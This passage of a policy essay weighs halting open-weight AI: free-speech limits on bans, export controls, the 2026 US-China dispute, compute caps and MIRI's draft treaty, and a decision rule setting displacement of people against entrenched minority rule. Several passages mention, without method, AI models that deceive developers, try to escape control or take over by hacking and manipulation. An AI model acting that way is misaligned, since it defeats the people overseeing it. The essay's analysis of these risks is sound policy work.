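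Strict scrutiny would be a serious obstacle to a halt meant to keep people from being outcompeted. The government would have to explain why it needed to ban publication when companies could replace staff with closed models anyway. It could more easily justify a ban on publishing a model that helped people make biological weapons, because a closed developer can refuse such requests.

Since nobody knows how the courts will rule, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system from the start. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal and prove that the film was unprotected. The 1999 panel found that encryption licensing lacked such safeguards. A licensing system can include them, but a flat ban can't, because it involves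 no individual decisions to review.

Existing American law also favours publication. The 2025 export rule covered only closed weights, and *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong essay, points out that export regulations exempt published information. Under the 2025 rule, a company could need a licence to send its weights privately to one foreign customer but not to post them publicly. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), the agency has never formally removed the rule but does not enforce it.

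The Commerce Department used its general export powers against Anthropic's closed models in June 2026. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls these powers broad but unsettled, because lawmakers designed them for goods and information that cross borders, while a closed model stays in the country and serves foreign customers through the cloud. Publishing weights online is closer to an export, but to restrict it, officials would have to remove the exemption for published information or Congress would have to pass a new law.

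### Where officials could enforce a ban

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The best chokepoints come before a model is published. Training a powerful model takes thousands of chips, a few firms make the best ones, and the developer usually has offices, staff and bank accounts that a court can reach. BIS's 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule* also required cloud providers that knew they were helping certain foreign customers train a covered model to ask whether the customer planned to export it.

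Governments can use the supply of chips to control AI development, but developers can get around the restrictions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. A week later it blacklisted seven South-East Asian companies. One, the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China.

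Officials could order platforms such as Hugging Face to remove a published model, but people could still share copies directly. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Sharing weights with a limited group is risky even if every member is fairly careful. If each of 100 organisations has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

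Officials could also forbid companies to use certain models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei objects that this would not stop criminals, since bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He is right about misuse, but a rule meant to protect jobs should target law-abiding businesses, because they are the ones that would replace their staff with AI. Such a rule could cover both open and closed models, and no one would have to recall files people have already downloaded. It would still put the country at a disadvantage against countries without one, as Bostrom warned.

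### China's part in a halt

An American halt would not stop Chinese companies, which publish most of the strongest open models. Just Security, a website on law and national security, argues that such a halt would probably not slow China and would instead push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a frontier model from scratch, so they will build on whatever models are available.

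China may restrict its own models for reasons unrelated to American policy. *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*, a podcast by the advisory firm Trivium China, discussed reports in July that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas transfers of weights and training data. At about the same time, President Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI.

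On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. Of the 40, 14 would be banned from export and 26 would need a licence, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Companies had to start registering exports of any of the 40 immediately, including transfers already under way. ChinaTalk found no earlier case of such an interim system and thinks the government wants better data before it decides what to license.

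The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says the controls would apply to large models that were trained on "important data" and also passed a threshold for size or rank. Shivam describes the data and the thresholds as separate grounds for control, so more models would be covered. China's cyberspace regulator defines important data as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or public safety, so developers may not know whether they have used any.

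The draft would not necessarily end open release. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and exports involving open-source AI would go through simpler procedures, such as automatic licences. Little would change if officials granted these licences routinely, but if officials became stricter, China could halt the open release of its strongest models without a treaty. The public had until 15 November to comment.

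Even a strict version would do little for foreign workers, because the ministry said the controls would not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A European company could still replace its translators with a Chinese model by using it online instead of downloading it.

### The American dispute of 2026

The American argument over open models intensified in July over Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. US officials accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP" and suggested sanctions. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the more plausible case against open weights is a trade argument about cheap Chinese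 exports.

The industry replied on 24 July with its open letter. By Lawfare's count, more than 230 companies and organisations joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in signing it. They include OpenAI and Google, whose strongest models are closed. The version Microsoft published admits that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that closed models also carry risks, since outsiders may not notice when one fails and a few providers become single points of failure.

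Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July Amodei replied on its website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous abilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the strongest AI and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and police, so whether the government also publishes weights makes little difference.

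He also worries about cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that pursue harmful aims, and grants that open models may make these risks worse. He rejects the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine would take years.

Amodei asked for three measures instead of a ban. The United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and should prevent smuggling. It should also act against large-scale distillation. All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. He said testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might join because it too has an interest in preventing biological weapons.

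His statement rules out the simplest explanation of the dispute, that closed developers want a ban to remove their competitors. But Anthropic would gain from some of his proposals, since its Chinese rivals would have fewer chips and could learn less from its models. The measures should therefore be judged by their effects rather than his motives.

The government did not adopt mandatory testing. President Trump had signed an order in June for a voluntary programme. Under it, developers could give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August officials explained the resulting framework to AI companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that it covers cybersecurity risks and leaves out open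 models.

The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the exemption also covers Chinese models and calls it a setback for Amodei. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. A month later the public still could not read the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

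Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the industry's campaign went too far. It agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but says their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because testing before release matters more when the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

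In November officials returned to narrower limits on Chinese AI. Hindustan Times reported that the administration was considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of it, and two Republican House committee chairmen recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal systems. Their party had just lost both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, so they will lose their chairmanships in January. Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies and chip sales to China but have not agreed on an AI bill.

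The FRONTIER Act may be the most relevant to whether AI will outcompete humans. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, was rewriting it to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Boudry thinks AI stays tame because people decide which models to develop, and such audits could show whether they still do. Trahan's Republican co-author had not accepted the changes, and the published descriptions mention no limit on how much of the work AI may do.

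### What the narrower rules would do about outcompetition

Lawfare describes the debate over open weights as being about existential risk and near-term misuse, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, censorship and data flowing to Beijing. Most proposals follow from these concerns. The White House framework is meant to identify cyber risks, and China's commerce ministry justifies its draft partly by citing the danger of attacks on infrastructure. These are serious problems, but preventing every cyberattack would not by itself stop AI from replacing a country's workers and officials.

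Pre-release testing would catch a model that helps terrorists or tries to escape control, so it could reduce the danger to human survival. But a safe, honest model that does the work of a million accountants would pass. Officials could add a test of how many jobs a model might replace, though they would have to decide how much replacement is too much, which is a political question that testing can't settle.

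In a staged release, a developer gives more people access to a model step by step. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, publishing larger versions over nine months while it watched for abuse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) look for a path between fully open and fully closed models in *Beyond the Binary*. But workers face competition once employers can buy access, which is usually the first stage.

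Chip controls could slow AI in the country that lacks chips and keep wages there higher for longer, because scarce computing power makes AI work more expensive. They could have the opposite effect in the United States. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. If chipmakers sold those chips to American companies instead, computing power in the United States would become slightly cheaper, and so would the AI that competes with American workers.

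Supporters of chip controls mainly want to keep the United States ahead in AI. Amodei argues that China cannot build models stronger than American ones without American chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Both can be true, because China could keep improving and still stay behind. An article in Lawfare, however, calls it a fallacy that denying rivals access keeps the United States ahead. A lead would help unaided people only if the leading country used it to slow AI development.

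Limiting private companies' use of Chinese models might help workers a little, as a side effect. In the earlier example, banning the cheaper open model would raise the ceiling on an hourly wage from 6 dollars back to 20 for some months, but customers would pay more.

### Stopping superhuman AI altogether

Aguirre would respond to outcompetition by stopping the strongest AI, whether open or closed. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he urges people to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence, and proposes capping the computation used to train a model at 10^27 operations and to run it at 10^20 operations a second. Governments would track the chips and data centres needed for such work. He would also impose strict liability on the riskiest systems, so their developers would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful.

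He considers AI most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with only one or two of these could still be very useful. A program that only designs drugs, however well, needs people to decide what to do with its designs, and a general assistant that never acts alone also needs people to make decisions. This distinction fits the problem of outcompetition much better than the one between open and closed models, because an AI with all three qualities could completely replace a person.

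The caps would not protect jobs by themselves. If a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, as in the estimates Restrepo cites, a single system at Aguirre's limit could match the computing power of 100 to 10,000 brains. A company could also run many smaller systems side by side. Protecting workers would therefore depend on the limits on autonomy. Inspectors would find these harder to check than the number of chips, because developers can turn an assistant into an agent with a little software that lets it act on its own answers.

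The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those between 10^22 and 10^24. Members would also register and monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so an unregistered cluster would need at least about two years of constant computing to reach the banned level.

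The limits differ enormously in how much hardware they allow:

| Training limit | Purpose | Chips needed to reach it in three months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | A worldwide ban in the MIRI draft | About 130 |
| 10^26 operations | A trigger for export licences in the 2025 US rule and China's draft | About 13,000 |
| 10^27 operations | Aguirre's cap on all training | About 130,000 |

Because better methods could make even 10^24 operations dangerous, the MIRI draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. This ban could be the hardest part to defend in U.S. courts if *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* is right that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms. The treaty would also need intrusive inspections, and it would let members use cyberattacks or military force against dangerous projects as a last resort. Its drafters admit that the political will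 for such an agreement does not yet exist.

The treaty would protect people's survival and influence more directly than a ban on publishing weights, because it would stop companies and governments from building AI that could replace people entirely. It would not undo the effects of existing AI. The draft lets people keep using current models, so employers could keep automating with them, and wages for work those models do well could fall further as chips became cheaper.

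If a treaty to halt training worked, a ban on open release would add little, since nobody could lawfully train a stronger model and then publish it. The treaty members would still have to decide whether anyone could ever release the closed models that companies had already trained, which would be among the strongest AI in existence.

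## How to weigh the two dangers

Halting open development might make AI less likely to displace people, but it might also make a few people more likely to gain lasting control over everyone else. Neither disaster has happened before, so nobody can work out the odds from past cases. A simple rule can still show which estimates matter most and how much they would have to change to alter the answer.

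### A decision rule

Let D be the loss if AI displaces people, and T the loss if a small group establishes lasting rule that nobody can remove or check. Without a halt, these outcomes have chances p and q. The expected loss, which weights each loss by its chance, is p × D + q × T.

Suppose a halt lowers the chance of displacement by d and raises the chance of unaccountable rule by t. People also forgo benefits worth B, such as cheap models for small businesses. The expected loss with a halt is (p − d) × D + (q + t) × T + B. The halt is better if this total is smaller than the total without it, which happens when

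d × D > t × T + B

A halt on open-source AI might lower the chance of displacement by 5 percentage points and raise the chance of unaccountable rule by 10 points, with no loss of benefits. In that case, the halt is better only if displacement is more than twice as bad as unaccountable rule. If the halt lowers the chance of displacement by 15 points instead, displacement only has to be more than two-thirds as bad.

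These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured d or t, but the answer is sensitive to them. Two people who think the outcomes equally bad will disagree about the halt if one puts d at 5 points and the other at 15. Forgone benefits make a halt harder to justify in both cases. If B is worth 2 per cent of T, displacement has to be more than 2.4 times as bad in the first example and 0.8 times as bad in the second.

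The estimates d and D must refer to the same loss, whether of wages, influence or survival, so multiplying the jobs a halt might save by the loss from human extinction would be invalid. If only open release were banned, d would probably be small for wages, because employers could still buy closed models, and open models are only months behind them.

The reduction d also cannot exceed the chance p, since a halt cannot remove more danger than there is. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9 per cent. On that estimate, no halt could lower the chance of extinction by 15 points, and a halt that lowered it by 5 points would have to remove more than half of the danger.

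Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin, had a similar estimate of the risk and called it almost the most inconvenient one possible. He thought the benefits of AI would far outweigh a risk of one in a thousand, but a risk of one in two would make the present course crazy. Buterin compared this to Covid, saying people would have agreed to close everything for a virus that killed 45 per cent of its victims and would have ignored one no worse than flu, but Covid fell in between.

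Either d or t could also be negative. Belrose expects a pause to favour careless developers, which could make displacement more likely. But a ban might also deprive some plotters of a useful model, and if it hindered more plotters than it helped, it would reduce both dangers.

### Choices that are hard to undo

The rule treats the halt as a single choice made today, but a government could also wait and learn more. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, writes of technology in general that "We can invent but we cannot un-invent". Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone either, which is a reason to wait before doing it.

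Suppose a developer can publish a model now or test it for a year first, and the model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. Publishing it brings benefits worth 100 if it is safe and does harm worth 500 if it is dangerous, so publishing now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500, or 40. If waiting a year reduces the benefits to 90 but the tests show for certain whether the model is dangerous, the developer can publish the model only if it is safe, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 90, or 81.

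Waiting is then about twice as good as publishing now, and publishing now is better than never publishing. But if the developer learns nothing from the tests and publishes anyway, waiting is worth only 31. The case for delay therefore depends on what people learn or prepare in the meantime.

A legislature can repeal a ban, but nobody can recall a published model. The ban may lose this advantage if it helps to entrench rule that is as hard to undo as publication. If the people who hold the closed model use the year to seize lasting power, the public may never get to make the choice it postponed. Suppose that loss is 1,000 points on the same scale. Waiting gained 41 points, so it is better than publishing only if the chance of such a seizure during the year is below 4.1 per cent.

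Someone who fears entrenched rule will therefore want AI spread widely before anyone can gain that much power. A ban that expired after a year unless the legislature renewed it would reduce that risk, as long as the legislature could still refuse.

### When one danger leads to the other

Lasting rule by a small group could itself lead to displacement, because rulers whose AI does all the work could leave their subjects without income or influence, or let them die.

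Let r be the chance that such a regime would go on to displace its own people. If d counts only displacement through open competition, the halt also adds t × r to the chance of displacement, so the real reduction is d − t × r. The rule becomes

(d − t × r) × D > t × T + B

Suppose r is one half. In the example with d at 5 points and t at 10, the reduction is 5 − 10 × 0.5, or zero, so the halt is not worth having however bad displacement would be. With d at 15 points, the reduction is 10, and the halt is worth having only if displacement is worse than unaccountable rule, rather than more than two-thirds as bad. So people who fear displacement most also have reason to worry about who would hold AI after a halt.

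Wide access to AI could also end in rule by a few. Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that where attack is easier than defence, spreading AI leaves people in constant danger, either of a catastrophe or of someone who poses as their protector and stays in power permanently.

In the 80,000 Hours interview he explained why he doubted that many AI systems could keep each other in check. If every system grows at the same exponential rate, the ratios between their capabilities stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, the leader pulls away. For example, suppose each system's growth rate is proportional to its capability and one system starts 10 per cent ahead of another. By the time the leader has grown tenfold, it is twice as capable as its rival. The more likely such a race is, the less a halt adds to the chance of unaccountable rule, because that rule could well arise without a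 halt.

### Options besides a halt

Governments have more than two options. One is to delay the technology for everyone, which respondents in Buterin's 2023 polls preferred to a monopoly. But the polls are weak evidence for any policy, and not only because the samples were small and drawn from his own followers. Respondents had to assume that the technology was too dangerous to give to everyone, so they could not choose open release. They also had to assume that a delay would work, which is the hardest part to achieve.

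The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports a larger survey, of 2,000 American adults, from the autumn of 2025. In it, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for the majority position, which is a reason for caution about how it framed the questions. The answers also concern whether to build superhuman AI, not who should control it. At best, surveys can show how bad people think D and T would be, but the public has no special knowledge of d or t.

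A sensible way to choose among the three options is to estimate the expected loss of each and pick the one with the smallest. Delay for everyone does well if it lowers the chance of displacement without giving anyone a monopoly. However, it makes B larger, because everyone goes without the benefits. It is also hard to enforce against secret projects.

Buterin's 2025 essay proposes a way to create such a delay. Industrial AI hardware would include a chip that lets it keep running only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for all machines or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured company or army. This is meant to make it possible to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years if AI showed signs of causing a catastrophe. He thinks a year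 of emergency effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

The pause would bind everyone equally, so it should add much less to the chance of unaccountable rule than a ban that lets closed developers keep working. But each of the three bodies could stop the world's industrial AI by withholding its signature, so all three would be targets for pressure. The plan also depends on a visible warning, and gradual disempowerment might never produce one, because obedient AI could take over work and decisions without any alarming incident.

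His milder proposal is legal liability for harm, mainly for users, who decide what an AI does, and partly for the companies that develop models or offer them as a service, which can afford to pay. He also suggests liability for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks, which would push them to secure it. Nielsen's similar idea, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), is a danger tax on AI companies that would cover harm from the open models they release. Liability would do little about AI outcompeting people, however, since an employer who replaces a worker with AI has usually broken no law.

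Buterin calls both the pause and liability stopgaps, because whatever a supercomputer can do today, a laptop will probably be able to do five years later. He wants to use the time they provide to build defences. An AI trying to take over might hack computers, release a plague or manipulate people, so he would invest in secure software, clean indoor air and rapid vaccines, and tools that help people judge what is true. These would lower the danger to human survival without giving anyone more power. They would not help a worker whose employer prefers a cheaper AI, and he relies on merging people with AI to deal with that.

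### Fear of anarchy and fear of totalitarianism

Wiblin suggested, and Buterin agreed, that the real disagreement over a halt may be that some people mainly fear what happens if nobody is in charge, while others mainly fear whoever would be in charge. People with the first fear see strong central control as the lesser evil. People with the second reject any plan that requires it, however real they think the danger from AI is. Supporters and opponents of a halt often argue instead about technical matters, such as whether an AI would deceive its developers.

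Wiblin and Buterin both thought experience shapes these fears. Wiblin traced his trust in authority to growing up in Australia under a fairly benevolent government, and Buterin replied that he came from Russia. Buterin also pointed out that libertarians are not the only ones who distrust authority, because governments distrust each other for the same reason. He said many people might accept their own government ruling the world, but few would accept rule by a major government picked at random.

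In the decision rule, this disagreement is mostly about t and T. Suppose two people agree that a halt would lower the chance of displacement by 5 points and that B is zero. One trusts the authorities and puts t at 2 points, so she supports the halt if displacement is more than 0.4 times as bad as unaccountable rule. The other trusts them less and puts t at 10 points, so he supports it only if displacement is more than twice as bad. Because they differ over how far to trust the authorities, they could argue about AI's technical dangers without discovering why they disagree.

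The best evidence here is how governments and companies behave once they have limited powers over a technology. Buterin cites nuclear weapons as an encouraging case because the monitoring, though intrusive, has stayed focused on those weapons. He thinks the line between dangerous and safe AI is less clear, which would make it easier for officials to extend their powers. People who fear totalitarianism would have reason to lower t if officials used AI controls only against the dangers that justified them and gave them up when those dangers passed. Using the controls against critics or political opponents would give people who trust authority reason to raise it.

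The US government's actions in 2026 give some support to both sides. The Commerce Department lifted its order against Anthropic's models within three weeks, but the Defence Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom starts from the danger that nobody is in charge. His 2019 paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

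According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police cannot reliably stop every small group from breaking the law, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

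Bostrom illustrates the hypothesis with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. In that case, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them the secret. In what Bostrom considers the optimistic version, once cities began to explode, governments would have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, paid informers and raided homes.

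Training a frontier AI model takes scarce chips, as a real bomb takes scarce material, but copying a published model is as easy as assembling the imaginary bomb. The hypothesis therefore supports banning open release if a published model could let a small group cause a catastrophe.

The Next Web (2019) lists Bostrom's four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technological development, narrow the range of human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, and establish effective global governance. He writes that general protection against discoveries that put mass destruction within anyone's reach would need surveillance of everyone, everywhere, in real time. But he also describes narrower measures for biology, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a DNA synthesis machine. A closed AI model that people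 use through a service is a similar arrangement.

Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends him against the charge that he simply recommends mass surveillance, quoting his statement that the strength of the reason for surveillance and global governance is "roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true".

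The same reasoning applies to a halt. Suppose a halt would cut the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points in a vulnerable world and by nothing in a safe one. Then d is 5 points if the hypothesis has a 25 per cent chance of being true, and 15 points if it has a 75 per cent chance. These are the two values in the earlier examples, so the probability of the hypothesis alone could decide whether to halt.

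Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which technology that makes extinction nearly inevitable is extremely unlikely to appear, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He thinks the choice between the two underlies many disputes about extreme risks. For most of his life he implicitly believed in a friendly world, but he now doubts that open, aggressive exploration of basic science should continue forever.

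The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about which hypothesis is right. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the world is vulnerable or friendly, and that a vulnerable world has a 1 per cent chance of disaster each decade. After a century without disaster, she should lower her estimate of the chance that it is vulnerable only from 50 per cent to about 47.

Nielsen uses a thought experiment to show how a danger might stay hidden. He imagines a planet whose atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out fires, and whose sand is magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But once they understood enough chemistry to make oxygen and an intense spark, one of them could start a fire that spread through the sand and consumed everything.

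For AI, direct tests are better evidence than history. Researchers could measure how much a published model helps untrained people do something very destructive, and how quickly defenders can close the weaknesses it finds. The estimate of d should rise if the model helps a lot and defenders are slow, and fall if defenders consistently keep ahead.

Critics object more to Bostrom's remedy than to his claim that the world is vulnerable. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a forum post whose author claims little confidence in the details, rejects real-time worldwide surveillance partly because it makes permanent totalitarian rule more likely. Surveillance might also radicalise people and create more of the attackers it is meant to catch. These objections concern t and T, so someone can accept Bostrom's hypothesis and still oppose surveillance.

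The hypothesis also covers only part of what people fear from AI. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over ten years. An economy that grew richer while wages collapsed would not meet that definition. The closest case he describes to outcompetition is an economically useful process with disastrous global side effects that are hard to regulate. Similarly, each company would gain by replacing its staff even if the combined result harmed everyone.

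### Whether a successor would be a loss

Most arguments for a halt assume that D is enormous, at least if people die out. Some writers question this. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, addresses the "astronomical waste" argument, which holds that the future could contain so much value that a small reduction in the chance of losing it is worth a long delay. The post argues that this reasoning fits an asteroid that wipes out all complex life much better than it fits an AI takeover, because AI systems that replaced people could build an advanced civilisation of their own and create vast moral value. The main difference would be that its members were not biological humans.

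This lowers D without making it zero. Suppose the whole long-term future is worth 1,000, the loss to people now alive is 10, and unaccountable rule would be a loss of 200. With d at 5 points, t at 10 and no forgone benefits, a halt is better only if D exceeds 400. If AI successors created nothing of value, D would be 1,010 and the halt would be better. If they created 80 per cent of the value that people would have created, D would be 210 (10 + 200) and the halt would be worse.

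The view therefore depends on how much value the successors would create. This is partly a factual question about whether AI systems can be conscious and what they would pursue once nobody directed them. If researchers found good evidence that AI can have experiences that matter, D would fall for people who accept this way of counting. D would rise towards the full 1,000 if AI turned out to feel nothing, because the result would be the rich society without conscious beings that Bostrom feared in 2004.

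The rest depends on values. The calculation gives the people now alive a weight of 10 against a future worth 1,000, and many people would reject that ratio. Someone who cares mainly about her children and neighbours, or about the survival of humanity itself, would not accept an AI civilisation as compensation, however happy its members were. She could agree with every fact in the post and still think D is large enough to justify a halt.
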